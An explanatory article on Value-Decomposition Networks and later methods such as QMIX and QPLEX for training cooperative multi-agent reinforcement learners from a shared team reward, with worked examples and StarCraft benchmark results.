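# Thore Graepel and Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning

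## The problem of learning from one shared reward

Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN) is a method for training a team of artificial agents whose only feedback is one shared score. Eleven researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, released it as a preprint in June 2017. A year later, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018) condensed the work into a three-page extended abstract, *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*, for AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents. Peter Sunehag is the first author and Thore Graepel the last. Graepel joined DeepMind in 2015 and led its multi-agent research team, according to an undated speaker biography, CogX's *Thore Graepel*. The abstract does not list individual contributions, so it gives no basis for crediting the central idea to him or any other single author.

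### Reinforcement learning, alone and in a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Many methods learn an action-value function, Q(s, a), which is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Later rewards are usually given less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Once the action-values are accurate, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest value.

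Q-learning builds these values from experience. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives its update rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate. The expression in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes the latest reward. Suppose the old value is 4, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The newer estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the value moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 4.15. In large problems a neural network takes the place of the table of values. If the agent sees only part of the state, the network can work from the history of its observations instead.

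The standard model for a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent has its own actions and observations, and the observations usually show only part of the state. At every step all agents act at once, and their combined choice, the joint action, affects what happens next and produces a single team reward. Each agent's policy can use only that agent's own history. The joint action-value, Q_tot, is the expected future team reward after a given joint action.

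Separate views make the problem much harder. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can face 7 different histories. Each agent therefore has 2⁷ = 128 possible deterministic policies, and the team has 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps the team has 2⁶², more than four quintillion. Amato describes the worst-case complexity of an exact solution as essentially doubly exponential, so practical methods learn from samples and don't guarantee an optimal solution.

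The team reward also doesn't show which agents earned it. Moghaddasi (2026) explains in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* that an agent that did something useful, one that duplicated a teammate's work and one that achieved nothing all receive the same number. Working out how much each agent's action contributed is called credit assignment. Designers can sometimes write a separate reward for each agent by hand. But Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that cooperative tasks generally don't come with such rewards, and that individual rewards often fail to encourage an agent to make a sacrifice for the team.

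### One central learner

A designer can avoid credit assignment by treating the team as a single agent. A central controller gathers all the observations, runs ordinary Q-learning on Q_tot and chooses each agent's action. It estimates the value of joint actions, so it doesn't need to work out what each agent contributed.

A central controller must choose among joint actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 8 actions per agent, two agents have 8² = 64 joint actions, five have 32,768 and ten have 1,073,741,824. A standard deep Q-network has one output for every action it compares, so it would need over a billion outputs for ten agents. The number of possible joint observations grows in the same way. The controller must also receive observations and send actions to the agents at every step, both during and after training.

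Amato notes that choosing one agent's action at a time, each in light of the choices before it, makes the number of options grow by addition instead of multiplication, to 80 for ten agents with 8 actions each. AlphaStar, DeepMind's later program for the game StarCraft II, controls all its units with one central agent and picks the parts of its action in sequence. Choosing in sequence still doesn't let agents act on their own observations alone, because each choice depends on the others.

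Sunehag and colleagues found that central learning failed consistently even on fairly simple tasks with only two agents, so size does not explain everything. On several of these tasks, one agent did the work while the other stayed idle. The researchers call the idle one a lazy agent and trace the problem to the order in which the agents learn. Once one agent has a useful routine, the other still has to explore by trying actions of unknown value. Its attempts get in the first agent's way and lower the team reward, so training pushes the second agent towards doing nothing.

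A footnote in the 2017 preprint uses football as an example. Two players train with the number of goals as their team reward, and one becomes the better scorer. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so that player learns to avoid shooting. The value estimates may be correct at that stage, because at the weaker player's current skill it is better to leave the shot to the other. But a player who never shoots does not get better at it, so the learner never finds out what two good scorers could do.

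### Independent learners

In the opposite approach, each agent runs its own Q-learning on its own observations and the team reward, treating its teammates as part of the environment. These independent learners each compare only their own 8 actions, however large the team, and don't need to communicate.

Q-learning's guarantees for a single agent depend on the environment's rules staying fixed. That condition fails when the agent has teammates who are also learning. If one footballer learns to keep the ball because a teammate is a poor shot, that lesson is out of date once the teammate improves. Researchers call such a problem non-stationary.

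Agents with limited views can also credit their own actions for rewards a teammate earned. Suppose an agent turns left in an empty corridor while a teammate, out of sight, picks up an apple worth one point. Both receive the point, and the first agent's update raises the value it assigns to turning left. Sunehag and colleagues call this a spurious reward. Such rewards can distort the agent's ranking of actions because a teammate who is still learning does not earn them at a steady rate. If they arrived steadily, they would add about the same amount to every action's value and leave the ranking unchanged.

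Independent learning can go wrong even without hidden events or a changing state. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied repeated games in which two agents, A and B, each pick an action and both receive the same payoff. One of them, the climbing game, has three actions per agent:

| | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | A plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
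| B plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but at the start each agent faces a teammate who picks more or less at random. A's average payoff is then about −6.3 for action 1, −7.7 for action 2 and 3.7 for action 3. B's averages also favour action 3, so both agents drift towards it, for a reward of 5. While A keeps to action 3, B finds that action 2 yields 6. A then follows B to action 2, which raises the reward to 7, and they stay there. If either agent tries action 1 alone, both receive −30, so they could reach 11 only by switching to action 1 at the same time.

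Sunehag and colleagues cite Claus and Boutilier as evidence that independent Q-learners fail on an apparently trivial problem. More precisely, Claus and Boutilier showed that if exploration fades in a suitable way, independent learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, a joint action that neither agent can improve by changing its own action alone, but it may not be the best equilibrium. They also tested agents that observed each other's actions and learned a value for every joint action. Those agents did little better because they still chose by averaging over what the teammate was likely to do, so they could know of a better joint action and still fail to reach it. Part of the difficulty is therefore coordination, which better credit assignment alone would not solve.

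Amato writes that independent learning can still perform well, and describes several variants that deal with the averaging directly. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller published in 2000, only raises values and never lowers them, because it assumes that bad outcomes were a teammate's mistake. In the climbing game, each agent would come to value action 1 at 11 and choose it. The assumption fails when the environment itself is random, because the agent then treats a payoff that comes once in a thousand tries as certain. Hysteretic Q-learning does lower values after a poor result, but with a smaller learning rate than it uses to raise them.

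### Earlier remedies and what they require

Researchers studied credit assignment well before 2017. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer treated it as the problem of designing each agent's reward in a large system so that agents pursuing their own rewards produce a good result for the whole.

A poor choice can lead to bad results even if every agent is good at its own job. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give an example with two routers that each send one packet. Both can use a shared link, whose total cost is x³ when x packets use it. Each router also has its own second link, which has a cost of 2 for a single packet. Either router alone would choose the shared link, at a cost of 1. If both choose it, the total cost is 8, whereas it would be 4 if both used their second links.

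Their remedy became known as the difference reward. It is the team reward minus the team reward that would have followed without the agent's action:

D_i = r(s, a) − r(s, (a_−i, c_i))

Here, a is the joint action, and (a_−i, c_i) is the same joint action with agent i's part replaced by a default action c_i, such as doing nothing. Agent i cannot affect the second term, so any action that raises D_i raises the team reward by the same amount. If a team earns 10, and would have earned 10 without agent 1 but only 3 without agent 2, agent 1 receives 0 and agent 2 receives 7.

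The second term describes something that did not happen, so computing it takes detailed knowledge of the system's state. The usual method is to restore a simulator to the same moment and run it again, once for each agent. Someone also has to choose the default action, and Foerster and colleagues say it is generally unclear how to do so.

Difference rewards can help considerably where a suitable simulator exists. Moghaddasi trained eight simulated firefighting units (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) on a wildfire that a program could replay from any moment with the same random events. The burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, fell from 26.6% with the team reward to 20.9% with difference rewards, and it was lower with difference rewards in all eight matched pairs of runs. However, if two crews treat the same cell in the same way, both receive zero for it,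 because removing either one changes nothing.

In May 2017, a month before VDN appeared, Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA, which replaced the extra simulations with a learned estimate. COMA trains a central network to estimate Q_tot. An agent's credit is the estimate for the joint action taken, minus the average estimate over all the actions that agent could have taken while its teammates' actions stay the same. The average is weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each action. COMA did better than comparable methods on StarCraft combat tasks.

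Sunehag and colleagues object that a central value function of this kind is hard to learn without a simplifying structure. In Moghaddasi's experiments on the wildfire task, COMA-style networks predicted the team's return well, with an R² of about 0.9, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. Agents trained on this credit did no better than those trained on the plain team reward. Networks can predict return well and still get credit wrong because credit is a difference between two values, which can be much smaller than the error in either.

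Other researchers split the value function instead of the reward. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built one agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The result is globally optimal if the subagents learn by Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action actually taken next. Ordinary Q-learning does not give a globally optimal result, because each subagent updates as if its own best action will come next, while the arbitrator may pick a different one. Like VDN, Q-decomposition adds up values, but it needs a separate reward for each subagent, which a team with one shared reward does not have.

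Coordination graphs, which Carlos Guestrin and colleagues brought to reinforcement learning in 2002, reduce the number of joint actions to compare. In a coordination graph, Q_tot is a sum of terms that each depend on a few agents. If ten agents with eight actions each stand in a line and interact only with their neighbours, Q_tot has nine terms, one per neighbouring pair. For each of agent 9's actions, the program finds agent 10's best reply and records its value. It can then drop agent 10 from the problem and repeat the process along the line, checking 9 × 64 = 576 combinations instead of about a billion. But the designer has to know in advance who interacts with whom, and neighbours may have to exchange messages while they act. Sunehag and colleagues add that the 2002 method also relies on specified individual rewards.

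Designers may have only a team reward to work with, with no way to return the environment to an earlier state and no knowledge of which agents depend on which. They can often still train the agents together, using information from the whole team, and then have each agent act on its own observations alone. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and in 2017 Foerster and colleagues described how best to exploit it as an open question. VDN tried to use it to learn individual values from the team reward, with one network per agent and the agents' values constrained to add up to an estimate of Q_tot.

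## How Value-Decomposition Networks work and what the 2017 experiments found

VDN assumes that the joint action-value is approximately a sum with one term for each agent:

Q_tot(h, a) ≈ Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i)

Here h_i is agent i's own history and a_i is its action, while h and a are the histories and actions of the whole team. Training moves only the sum of the Q_i towards the team's rewards, so each Q_i is learned without a target of its own. Sunehag and colleagues therefore don't require a per-agent value to predict any reward. Amato points out that it is strictly a utility, a score for comparing actions, and not a value function.

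Adding the agents' values makes most sense when the team reward is a sum of separate contributions. Future team reward then splits into one share per agent. But agent 1's share can still depend on the whole state and on agent 2's behaviour, because agent 2 may block a corridor or reach an apple first. VDN replaces each share with an estimate based only on that agent's history. Amato writes that this approximation is exact in extreme cases such as full independence. In other cases it may be close, and even a poor approximation can lead the agents to the best actions.

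### One training step

The agents play episodes in which they mostly choose their highest-valued actions and occasionally try random ones. A program stores this experience, draws samples from it and processes each time step as follows:

1. Each network takes its own agent's history as input and outputs a value for every action that agent could take.
2. The program adds up the values of the actions that the agents actually took. This is the current estimate of Q_tot.
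3. It then finds each agent's highest value at the next time step, adds these up, multiplies the total by the discount factor γ and adds the team reward r. The result is the target.
4. It squares the difference between target and estimate, and adjusts the weights of all the networks to make it smaller.

The quantity to minimise is therefore

( r + γ Σ max Q_i(h_i′, a_i′) − Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i) )²

where h_i′ is agent i's history one step later and each maximum runs over that agent's next actions. The values in the target come from an older copy of the networks, which the program refreshes from time to time, so that the target doesn't move with every update. The agents in the 2017 experiments also used targets that look several rewards ahead, and trained on stretches of eight steps.

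Suppose the chosen actions have values of 2 and 1.5, so the estimate of Q_tot is 3.5. The team receives a reward of 1, the best next actions have values of 2.5 and 1.5, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × (2.5 + 1.5) = 4.6, so the error is 1.1. A small increase in either agent's value reduces this error by the same amount, so both networks receive the same error signal through the sum.

Over many updates, the networks can learn to credit their agents differently even though they receive equal signals. In the earlier example, one agent turns left in an empty corridor while a teammate, out of sight, picks up an apple. Early in training neither network predicts the point, so both values rise. But the agent in the corridor will often turn left when nobody is collecting an apple. The sum of the two values is then too high, and the value of turning left comes back down. The teammate's value for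 stepping onto a visible apple stays up because a point follows every time. Once the sum accounts for the point, the error is close to zero and turning left earns no credit. An independent learner would go on crediting the turn because it has no sum to compare the point against.

*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) describes VDN as assigning credit according to how well each agent's state and action predict the team's return. An agent can sometimes predict a reward it did nothing to cause, for example when it sees a teammate about to reach an apple, and VDN may then assign part of the value to the onlooker. As with steady spurious rewards, this is harmless if it raises the values of all the onlooker's actions equally.

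### Choosing actions separately

Each term in the sum depends on one agent's action, so changing that action leaves the other terms as they were. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the consequence in a short derivation:

max Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i) = Σ max Q_i(h_i, a_i)

The maximum on the left is over joint actions, and each maximum on the right is over a single agent's actions. Ten agents with eight actions each can therefore find the best of their roughly one billion joint actions by each comparing eight values. After training, the agents no longer need the sum, and each acts using its own network and history. The training target relies on the same equality, so it takes little computation even for a large team.

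The equality guarantees the best joint action according to the estimate, which may be wrong. Because Q_tot is a sum, one agent's mistake lowers it by the same amount whatever its teammates do. A sum can't represent payoffs like those of the climbing game, where action 1 is excellent or terrible depending on the teammate's choice.

### The credit that a sum assigns

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the credit exactly for a simplified version of VDN. They replace the neural networks with tables and treat learning as a series of least-squares fits. Each fit finds the per-agent values whose sums come closest to the targets in a fixed set of data. If every agent observes the state s directly, one fit gives

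Q_i(s, a_i) = E[ y | s, a_i ] − ((n − 1)/n) E[ y | s ] + w_i(s)

where y is the target and n is the number of agents. E[ y | s, a_i ] is the average target in the data when agent i takes action a_i, over whatever its teammates did. The formula subtracts a baseline, which is a fraction of the average target over all joint actions. The last term, w_i(s), is an arbitrary offset. It is the same for all of agent i's actions, so it doesn't change their ranking, and the offsets of all the agents add up to zero.

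The fraction (n − 1)/n makes the agents' shares add up to the correct total. Each agent's average reflects the reward of the whole team, so adding up n such averages would count the team's average reward n times. Together, the baselines subtract n − 1 of these copies. If every joint action brings the same reward, each agent receives 1/n of it, whereas COMA would give every agent zero credit. This constant gap doesn't matter in COMA, which uses credit only to adjust a policy, but Q-learning also has to estimate the total correctly.

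As an example, suppose agent 1 can earn 5 for the team by working and agent 2 can earn 3, and either can stay idle instead. The game ends after one choice, so the targets are simply the team payoffs:

| | Agent 2 idle | Agent 2 works |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 idle | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 1 works | 5 | 8 |

Both agents explore by choosing each action half the time. The average payoff is 4, and with two agents the baseline is half of that, or 2. With the offsets set to zero, the fit gives:

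| | Average team payoff | Per-agent value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 idle | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Agent 1 works | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Agent 2 idle | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 works | 5.5 | 3.5 |

These values reproduce all four payoffs. When both agents work, for instance, the sum is 4.5 + 3.5 = 8. Working is worth 5 more than idling for agent 1 and 3 more for agent 2. The fit recovers each agent's contribution exactly from team totals, without the simulator or default action that difference rewards require. The gap between working and idling doesn't depend on how often the teammate works. If agent 2 works nine times out of ten, agent 1's averages become 2.7 and 7.7, which are still 5 apart.

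The −0.5 doesn't mean that agent 1 loses anything by idling, because other values fit the payoffs equally well. For example, adding 0.5 to both of agent 1's values and subtracting it from both of agent 2's gives 0 and 5 for agent 1 and 0 and 3 for agent 2. An agent's choice depends on the difference between its own values, which this shift doesn't change.

The theorem assumes that the agents choose actions independently while collecting the data, and that every action has some chance of occurring. If both agents always worked or idled together, the data would contain only the payoffs 0 and 8, and any division of the 8 would fit. The theorem also assumes that each agent's observation reveals the full state. Wang and colleagues argue that a similarly simple formula is unlikely to exist without both assumptions, because it would also solve a general class of least-squares problems that has no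 known formula.

The agents in the 2017 experiments saw only a small part of their surroundings, so the theorem doesn't give the values they learned. The theorem also describes a single fit, and Wang and colleagues show that repeated fits can diverge on some data.

### The networks and their additions

In the 2017 experiments, each agent observed a 5 × 5 window with three colour values per square, or 75 numbers. A layer of 32 units processed the observation and passed the result to a 32-unit LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. This let the agent use its history as well as the current window. A final dueling layer estimated the value of the situation and how much better or worse than that each action was, then added the two to get the action-values. This speeds up learning because what the network learns about a situation applies to all the actions.

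The researchers then tested several additions to this design. Under weight sharing, both agents use the same network weights. This reduces the number of weights to learn, and experience from either agent improves the behaviour of both. It also gives the team a property that the researchers call agent invariance:

π(p(h)) = p(π(h))

Here π is the rule that turns the team's histories into actions, and p is any reordering of the agents. Agent invariance means that if two agents swapped histories, they would also swap actions. This works against laziness, since one agent can't be skilled and the other idle when both have the same history.

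Identical behaviour is a drawback in tasks that need specialists. The researchers therefore added role information, a code identifying the agent, to every observation. Two agents with shared weights can then behave differently in the same situation.

The team also tested information channels between the agents' networks. A low-level channel passes on the output of the first layer, and a high-level channel passes on the output of the LSTM. Agents with these channels must exchange signals while they act, so they no longer rely only on their own observations.

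### Switch, Fetch and Checkers

All the tasks take place in two-dimensional grid worlds with two players. Each player sees four squares ahead and two to either side. It has eight actions: four steps, two rotations, standing still and firing a beam that only lights up a row of squares.

In Switch, the players start at opposite ends of a map and each has to reach a goal at the other end, which earns the team one point. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one of them has to back out. In Fetch, both players start on the same side and collect items from the other side. A pick-up earns 3 points and a delivery 5, after which the item is available again. The best strategy is to alternate, with one player arriving at the pick-up point as the other gets back to base. Each game uses three maps: an open one, one with a single corridor and one with two.

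Checkers has a single map, which brings the number of tasks to seven. A wall of lemons separates the players from the apples. One player earns the team 10 points for an apple and loses it 10 for a lemon, while the other earns only 1 for an apple and loses only 1 for a lemon. The less sensitive player should therefore clear the lemons and leave the apples to its teammate.

The researchers compared nine architectures. One used independent learners, and six were versions of VDN with separate agents and different combinations of additions. The remaining two were centralised and took both players' observations as input. The combinatorial version estimated a value for each of the 64 joint actions, and the linear version estimated values for each player's own actions and added them up. The researchers trained each architecture ten times on each task from different random starting points, with 50,000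 episodes per run.

Sunehag and colleagues found that all the versions of VDN with separate agents did better on average than the other architectures. The linear centralised version was clearly behind them but well ahead of the independent learners and the combinatorial version. The researchers say they measured final performance over the last 1,000 episodes in one part of the paper and over the last 5,000 in another. They reached the same conclusion when they compared performance over the whole of training, which doesn't depend on that choice.

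The basic VDN agents and the independent learners have the same layers and differ only in the summation during training, so the gap in their performance is good evidence that summing helps. The two centralised versions support this, since both received the same observations and the one that adds up separate values did much better. That version did worse than separate VDN agents, which suggests that receiving all the observations can make learning harder even with only two players.

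A two-player test can't show how VDN performs in large teams, where it should have the greatest advantage. Two players have only 64 joint actions, which a network can easily list, and each player is responsible for a large part of the reward. In a team of fifty, one agent might affect the reward so little that its contribution would be hard to detect. The researchers left larger teams to future work. Their baselines also didn't include COMA or difference rewards, so the ranking doesn't show how VDN compares with other methods of credit assignment.

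### Lazy agents, shared weights and the learned split

VDN did not always prevent lazy agents. In Fetch with one corridor, the basic version without weight sharing still produced a lazy agent. This is probably because a player exploring the corridor gets in its teammate's way, so even accurate credit would discourage it from moving. Weight sharing gives the second player the skills that the first has learned, and when role information was added as well, the agents learned this task perfectly.

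Adding role information to weight sharing also improved results in Switch, where players benefit from not being identical. Two players with the same network and similar histories may both enter a corridor, or both back out of it.

In Checkers, by contrast, weight sharing caused problems. The researchers attribute this to one network having to produce values for two players whose rewards differ by a factor of ten. Information channels helped in this task, which the team had designed for that purpose. Low-level channels generally led to faster learning than high-level ones.

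Later work has also found that the value of sharing weights depends on the task. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports consistently strong results from sharing in a traffic task with similar agents, and weaker ones in three environments where agents have specialised roles. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) lists several compromises between one network for all agents and a separate network for each, such as sharing only some layers or giving each agent a different subset of the shared weights. In its experiments, the advantage of different policies disappeared as observations became richer, because agents with identical networks could then behave differently based on what they observed. The players in Switch see very little, which may be why an explicit role helped them.

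To see how VDN assigned credit, the researchers plotted the values of two agents with shared weights during a game of Fetch. Q_tot rose before the team received a reward and fell soon afterwards. When agent 2 was about to deliver an item, its value rose sharply while agent 1's stayed relatively flat. The plot also marks which agent earned each reward. VDN had learned to attribute most rewarding events to the right agent, even though it had received only the team reward.

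This is direct evidence that VDN can separate the agents' contributions, but it comes from only one game. Fetch also suits the method, since a single player makes each pick-up and delivery. Likewise, a single player reaches each goal in Switch and eats each fruit in Checkers. The players affect each other by blocking or clearing the way, but none of the seven tasks has a reward that requires two players to act at the same moment.

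## What a sum cannot represent, and how QMIX and later methods responded

In many tasks, as in the climbing game, the payoff depends on how the agents' actions combine, which a sum can't represent. An attack may succeed only if two agents join it, and a second repair may be wasted if the first was enough. VDN can only approximate such payoffs. In 2018, a group based mainly at Oxford introduced QMIX, which replaces the sum with a more flexible function. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives the full account and uses a small game to show what can go wrong with a sum.

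### The two-step game

In the first step, agent 1 alone decides which of two payoff tables the agents will play next. The first table gives a reward of 7 whatever they do. The second gives 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best plan is for agent 1 to pick the second table and for both agents to play B.

Rashid and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX for 5,000 episodes with entirely random actions, so that neither method would lack experience of any outcome. For the second table, the results were:

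| Joint action | Payoff | Best additive fit | VDN, learned | QMIX, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

The credit formula in the previous section gives the additive fit. The average payoff is 0.5 when an agent plays A and 4.5 when it plays B. Subtracting the baseline of 1.25, which is half the overall average of 2.5, gives each agent a value of −0.75 for A and 3.25 for B. When both agents play B, their values add up to 6.5.

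VDN still ranks the joint actions in the second table correctly, but it makes a mistake one step earlier, when agent 1 chooses between the tables. Q-learning values each choice by the best value available afterwards, which VDN estimates as 7 for the first table and 6.5 for the second. VDN learned values of 6.94 for choosing the first table and about 6.35 for choosing the second, so its agents choose the first and receive 7. QMIX learned 6.93 and 7.92, so its agents choose the second and receive 8.

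The size of VDN's error depends on how the agents explore. Switching to B adds 1 to the payoff if the teammate plays A and 7 if the teammate plays B, a difference of 6. If each agent plays B with probability p, the additive fit undervalues the best joint action by 6(1 − p)². The error is 1.5 under random play but only 0.015 if each agent plays B 95% of the time, which would be small enough for VDN to choose the second table. Random play isolates what a sum can represent, but it overstates the error for agents that mostly take their best actions.

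### Monotonic mixing

Agents can choose their actions separately as long as each agent's best action by its own Q_i together form the best joint action by Q_tot. Researchers now call this condition Individual-Global-Max, or IGM. A sum satisfies it, but so do many other functions. QMIX uses those in which raising any per-agent value never lowers Q_tot:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

This guarantees IGM because, from any joint action, switching agent 1 to the action it values most raises Q_1 or leaves it the same, so Q_tot can't fall. Switching each of the other agents in the same way can't lower Q_tot either. Every agent is then taking the action it values most, and no joint action has a higher Q_tot.

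The second table of the two-step game fits this form. If both agents value A at 0 and B at 1, their values add up to 0, 1 or 2. An increasing function that turns these totals into 0, 1 and 8 reproduces every payoff.

In QMIX, a small neural network called the mixing network learns this function. It takes the per-agent values as inputs, and all its weights are zero or positive, so its output can't fall when an input rises. Other networks, called hypernetworks, produce the weights from the global state, which is available only during training. An absolute-value operation removes any minus signs. Because the state sets the weights instead of being an input to the mixing network, the state can raise or lower Q_tot freely. The agents don't need the mixing network after training.

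### Payoffs that monotonic mixing excludes

Under monotonic mixing, the benefit of an action can vary with the teammates' choices, but it can't turn into a loss. Each agent has one ranking of its actions, which has to hold whatever the others do. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a game that breaks this rule:

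| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | −12 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 8, but the team receives −12 if only one agent plays action 1. If both agents rank action 1 first, a monotonic function must assign these −12 pairs values at least as high as those of the safer pairs, in which neither agent plays action 1. When the data cover all nine pairs equally, the best such fit assigns 8 to the best pair and −5 to the other eight, with a total squared error of 410.

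Ranking action 3 first gives a closer fit. The function can then assign −8 to every pair that includes action 1, 5 to the pair in which both agents choose action 3, and 1 to the remaining three pairs. The total error is 326, so training favours this fit and the agents collect 5. The best pair, worth 8, has an estimated value of −8. VDN's additive fit leads to the same choice.

QMIX can sometimes find the best joint action even when it can't represent all the payoffs. Rashid and colleagues change the 0 in the two-step game to 2, so that each agent does best by matching the other's action. QMIX still learns the correct maximum of 8 because the neighbouring payoffs include no large penalty.

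Penalties also matter in larger tasks. In an experiment by Tao and colleagues, eight predators chase prey that at least two of them must catch together, and a lone attempt brings a penalty. All the methods they compared, including QMIX, did well without a penalty. With a penalty of 5, the existing methods learned to avoid capturing prey and earned a return of about zero.

### StarCraft results and the source of QMIX's gain

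Rashid and colleagues also compared the methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battles that they built from StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each friendly unit and sees only its surroundings, while the game's scripted program controls the enemy. The team earns reward for damage, kills and victory. The researchers trained each method five times per battle and reported the median win rate near the end of training. Five of the battles show the range of results:

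| Battle | Units | Independent learners | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 8 against 8 | 10% | 84% | 97% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 against 64 | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| MMM2 | 10 against 12 | 0% | 1% | 69% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 against 30 | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 against 24 | 99% | 94% | 85% |

Over all 14 battles, these win rates average 31% for independent learners, 53% for VDN and 65% for QMIX. Three battles (2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m) account for nearly all of QMIX's lead over VDN. In most of the others, the two methods were within a few points of each other.

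To check whether the harder battles contain payoffs that a sum can't represent, as these results might suggest, the researchers removed or changed parts of QMIX and retrained it on 3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. They also plotted the functions that the mixing network had learned, and were surprised to find them almost linear at nearly every time step. In one 53-step episode of 2c_vs_64zg, the function was noticeably curved only near the end.

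Part of QMIX's gain over VDN came from using the global state. Adding a learned term that depends only on the state improved VDN, though not to QMIX's level. Each agent sees only part of the battle, so a sum of values based on local views can't account for things that no agent has seen, such as the health of a distant enemy.

Most of the remaining gain came from a mixer that was easier to train. A version of QMIX with a single linear layer matched the original on 3s5z but fell behind on the other two battles. A version with two linear layers and no nonlinear step between them recovered most of QMIX's performance, even though it can represent only the same linear functions as a single layer. The two-layer version also reduced its error faster in a separate test on random data. The full nonlinear mixer kept a slight advantage only on 2c_vs_64zg.

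In any one state, a linear mixer is a weighted sum, so it can't represent the second table of the two-step game. The single-layer version earned only 7 in that game, the same as VDN. Most of QMIX's gain in StarCraft therefore came from something other than the flexibility that the game illustrates. Tao and colleagues suggest that SMAC needs so little of that flexibility because one unit's action at a single step has little effect on the result of a battle.

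The gap between VDN and QMIX also depended on the agents' own networks. Adding a layer to each agent's network greatly improved VDN on MMM2, although it still didn't match QMIX. The 2020 win rates are results for particular implementations, and VDN's low scores aren't the best a sum can achieve.

### QTRAN and QPLEX

QTRAN, which Kyunghwan Son and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns an unrestricted estimate of Q_tot alongside a VDN-style sum. The agents use the sum to choose their actions, and it must equal the unrestricted estimate at the joint action they choose and be at least as high everywhere else. In the 3 × 3 game, each agent could value actions 1, 2 and 3 at 4, 1.5 and 2.5, so the best pair adds up to 8. The sums for the mismatched pairs are far too high but still below 8, so the agents choose correctly.

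Enforcing these conditions exactly would mean checking every joint action. QTRAN instead adds penalties to the training error, which encourage the conditions to hold without guaranteeing it. When Rashid and colleagues tested QTRAN on three StarCraft battles, it performed poorly on 3s5z and took far longer than VDN to learn an easier one.

QPLEX, from 2021, builds IGM into the network. It splits Q_tot into the value of the joint action the agents currently prefer and a second term, which is zero for that joint action and never positive for any other. The second term can depend on what all the agents do, so the network can assign −12 to a mismatch without lowering the value of the best pair. Wang and colleagues say QPLEX covers every function that satisfies IGM, though they note it may not scale as well.

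### Divergence and suboptimal stable points

With a sum, the value estimates may never converge. Suppose three of a state's four joint actions lead back to the same state, and the fourth leads to a dead end with value 0. No action gives an immediate reward. If the current estimate of the state's value is V, the training targets are γV for three joint actions and 0 for the fourth. With equal amounts of data on each, the best additive fit assigns 1.25γV to the highest-valued joint action. This becomes the next estimate of the state's value, so a positive estimate grows with every fit if γ is above 0.8.

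Wang and colleagues found the same threshold in a game with two agents and two states. With uniformly random data and γ above 0.8, the estimates grew without limit from any starting point. VDN with neural networks also diverged on this game.

The problem is smaller when the data come from agents that mostly follow their current policy. In the example above, if each agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time, the fit overestimates the highest value by 0.25% instead of 25%. Wang and colleagues proved that with little enough exploration, additive Q-learning has at least one stable set of values that leads to the optimal policy. This result is local, meaning that learning can stay near a good solution once it gets there but may not get there from every starting point.

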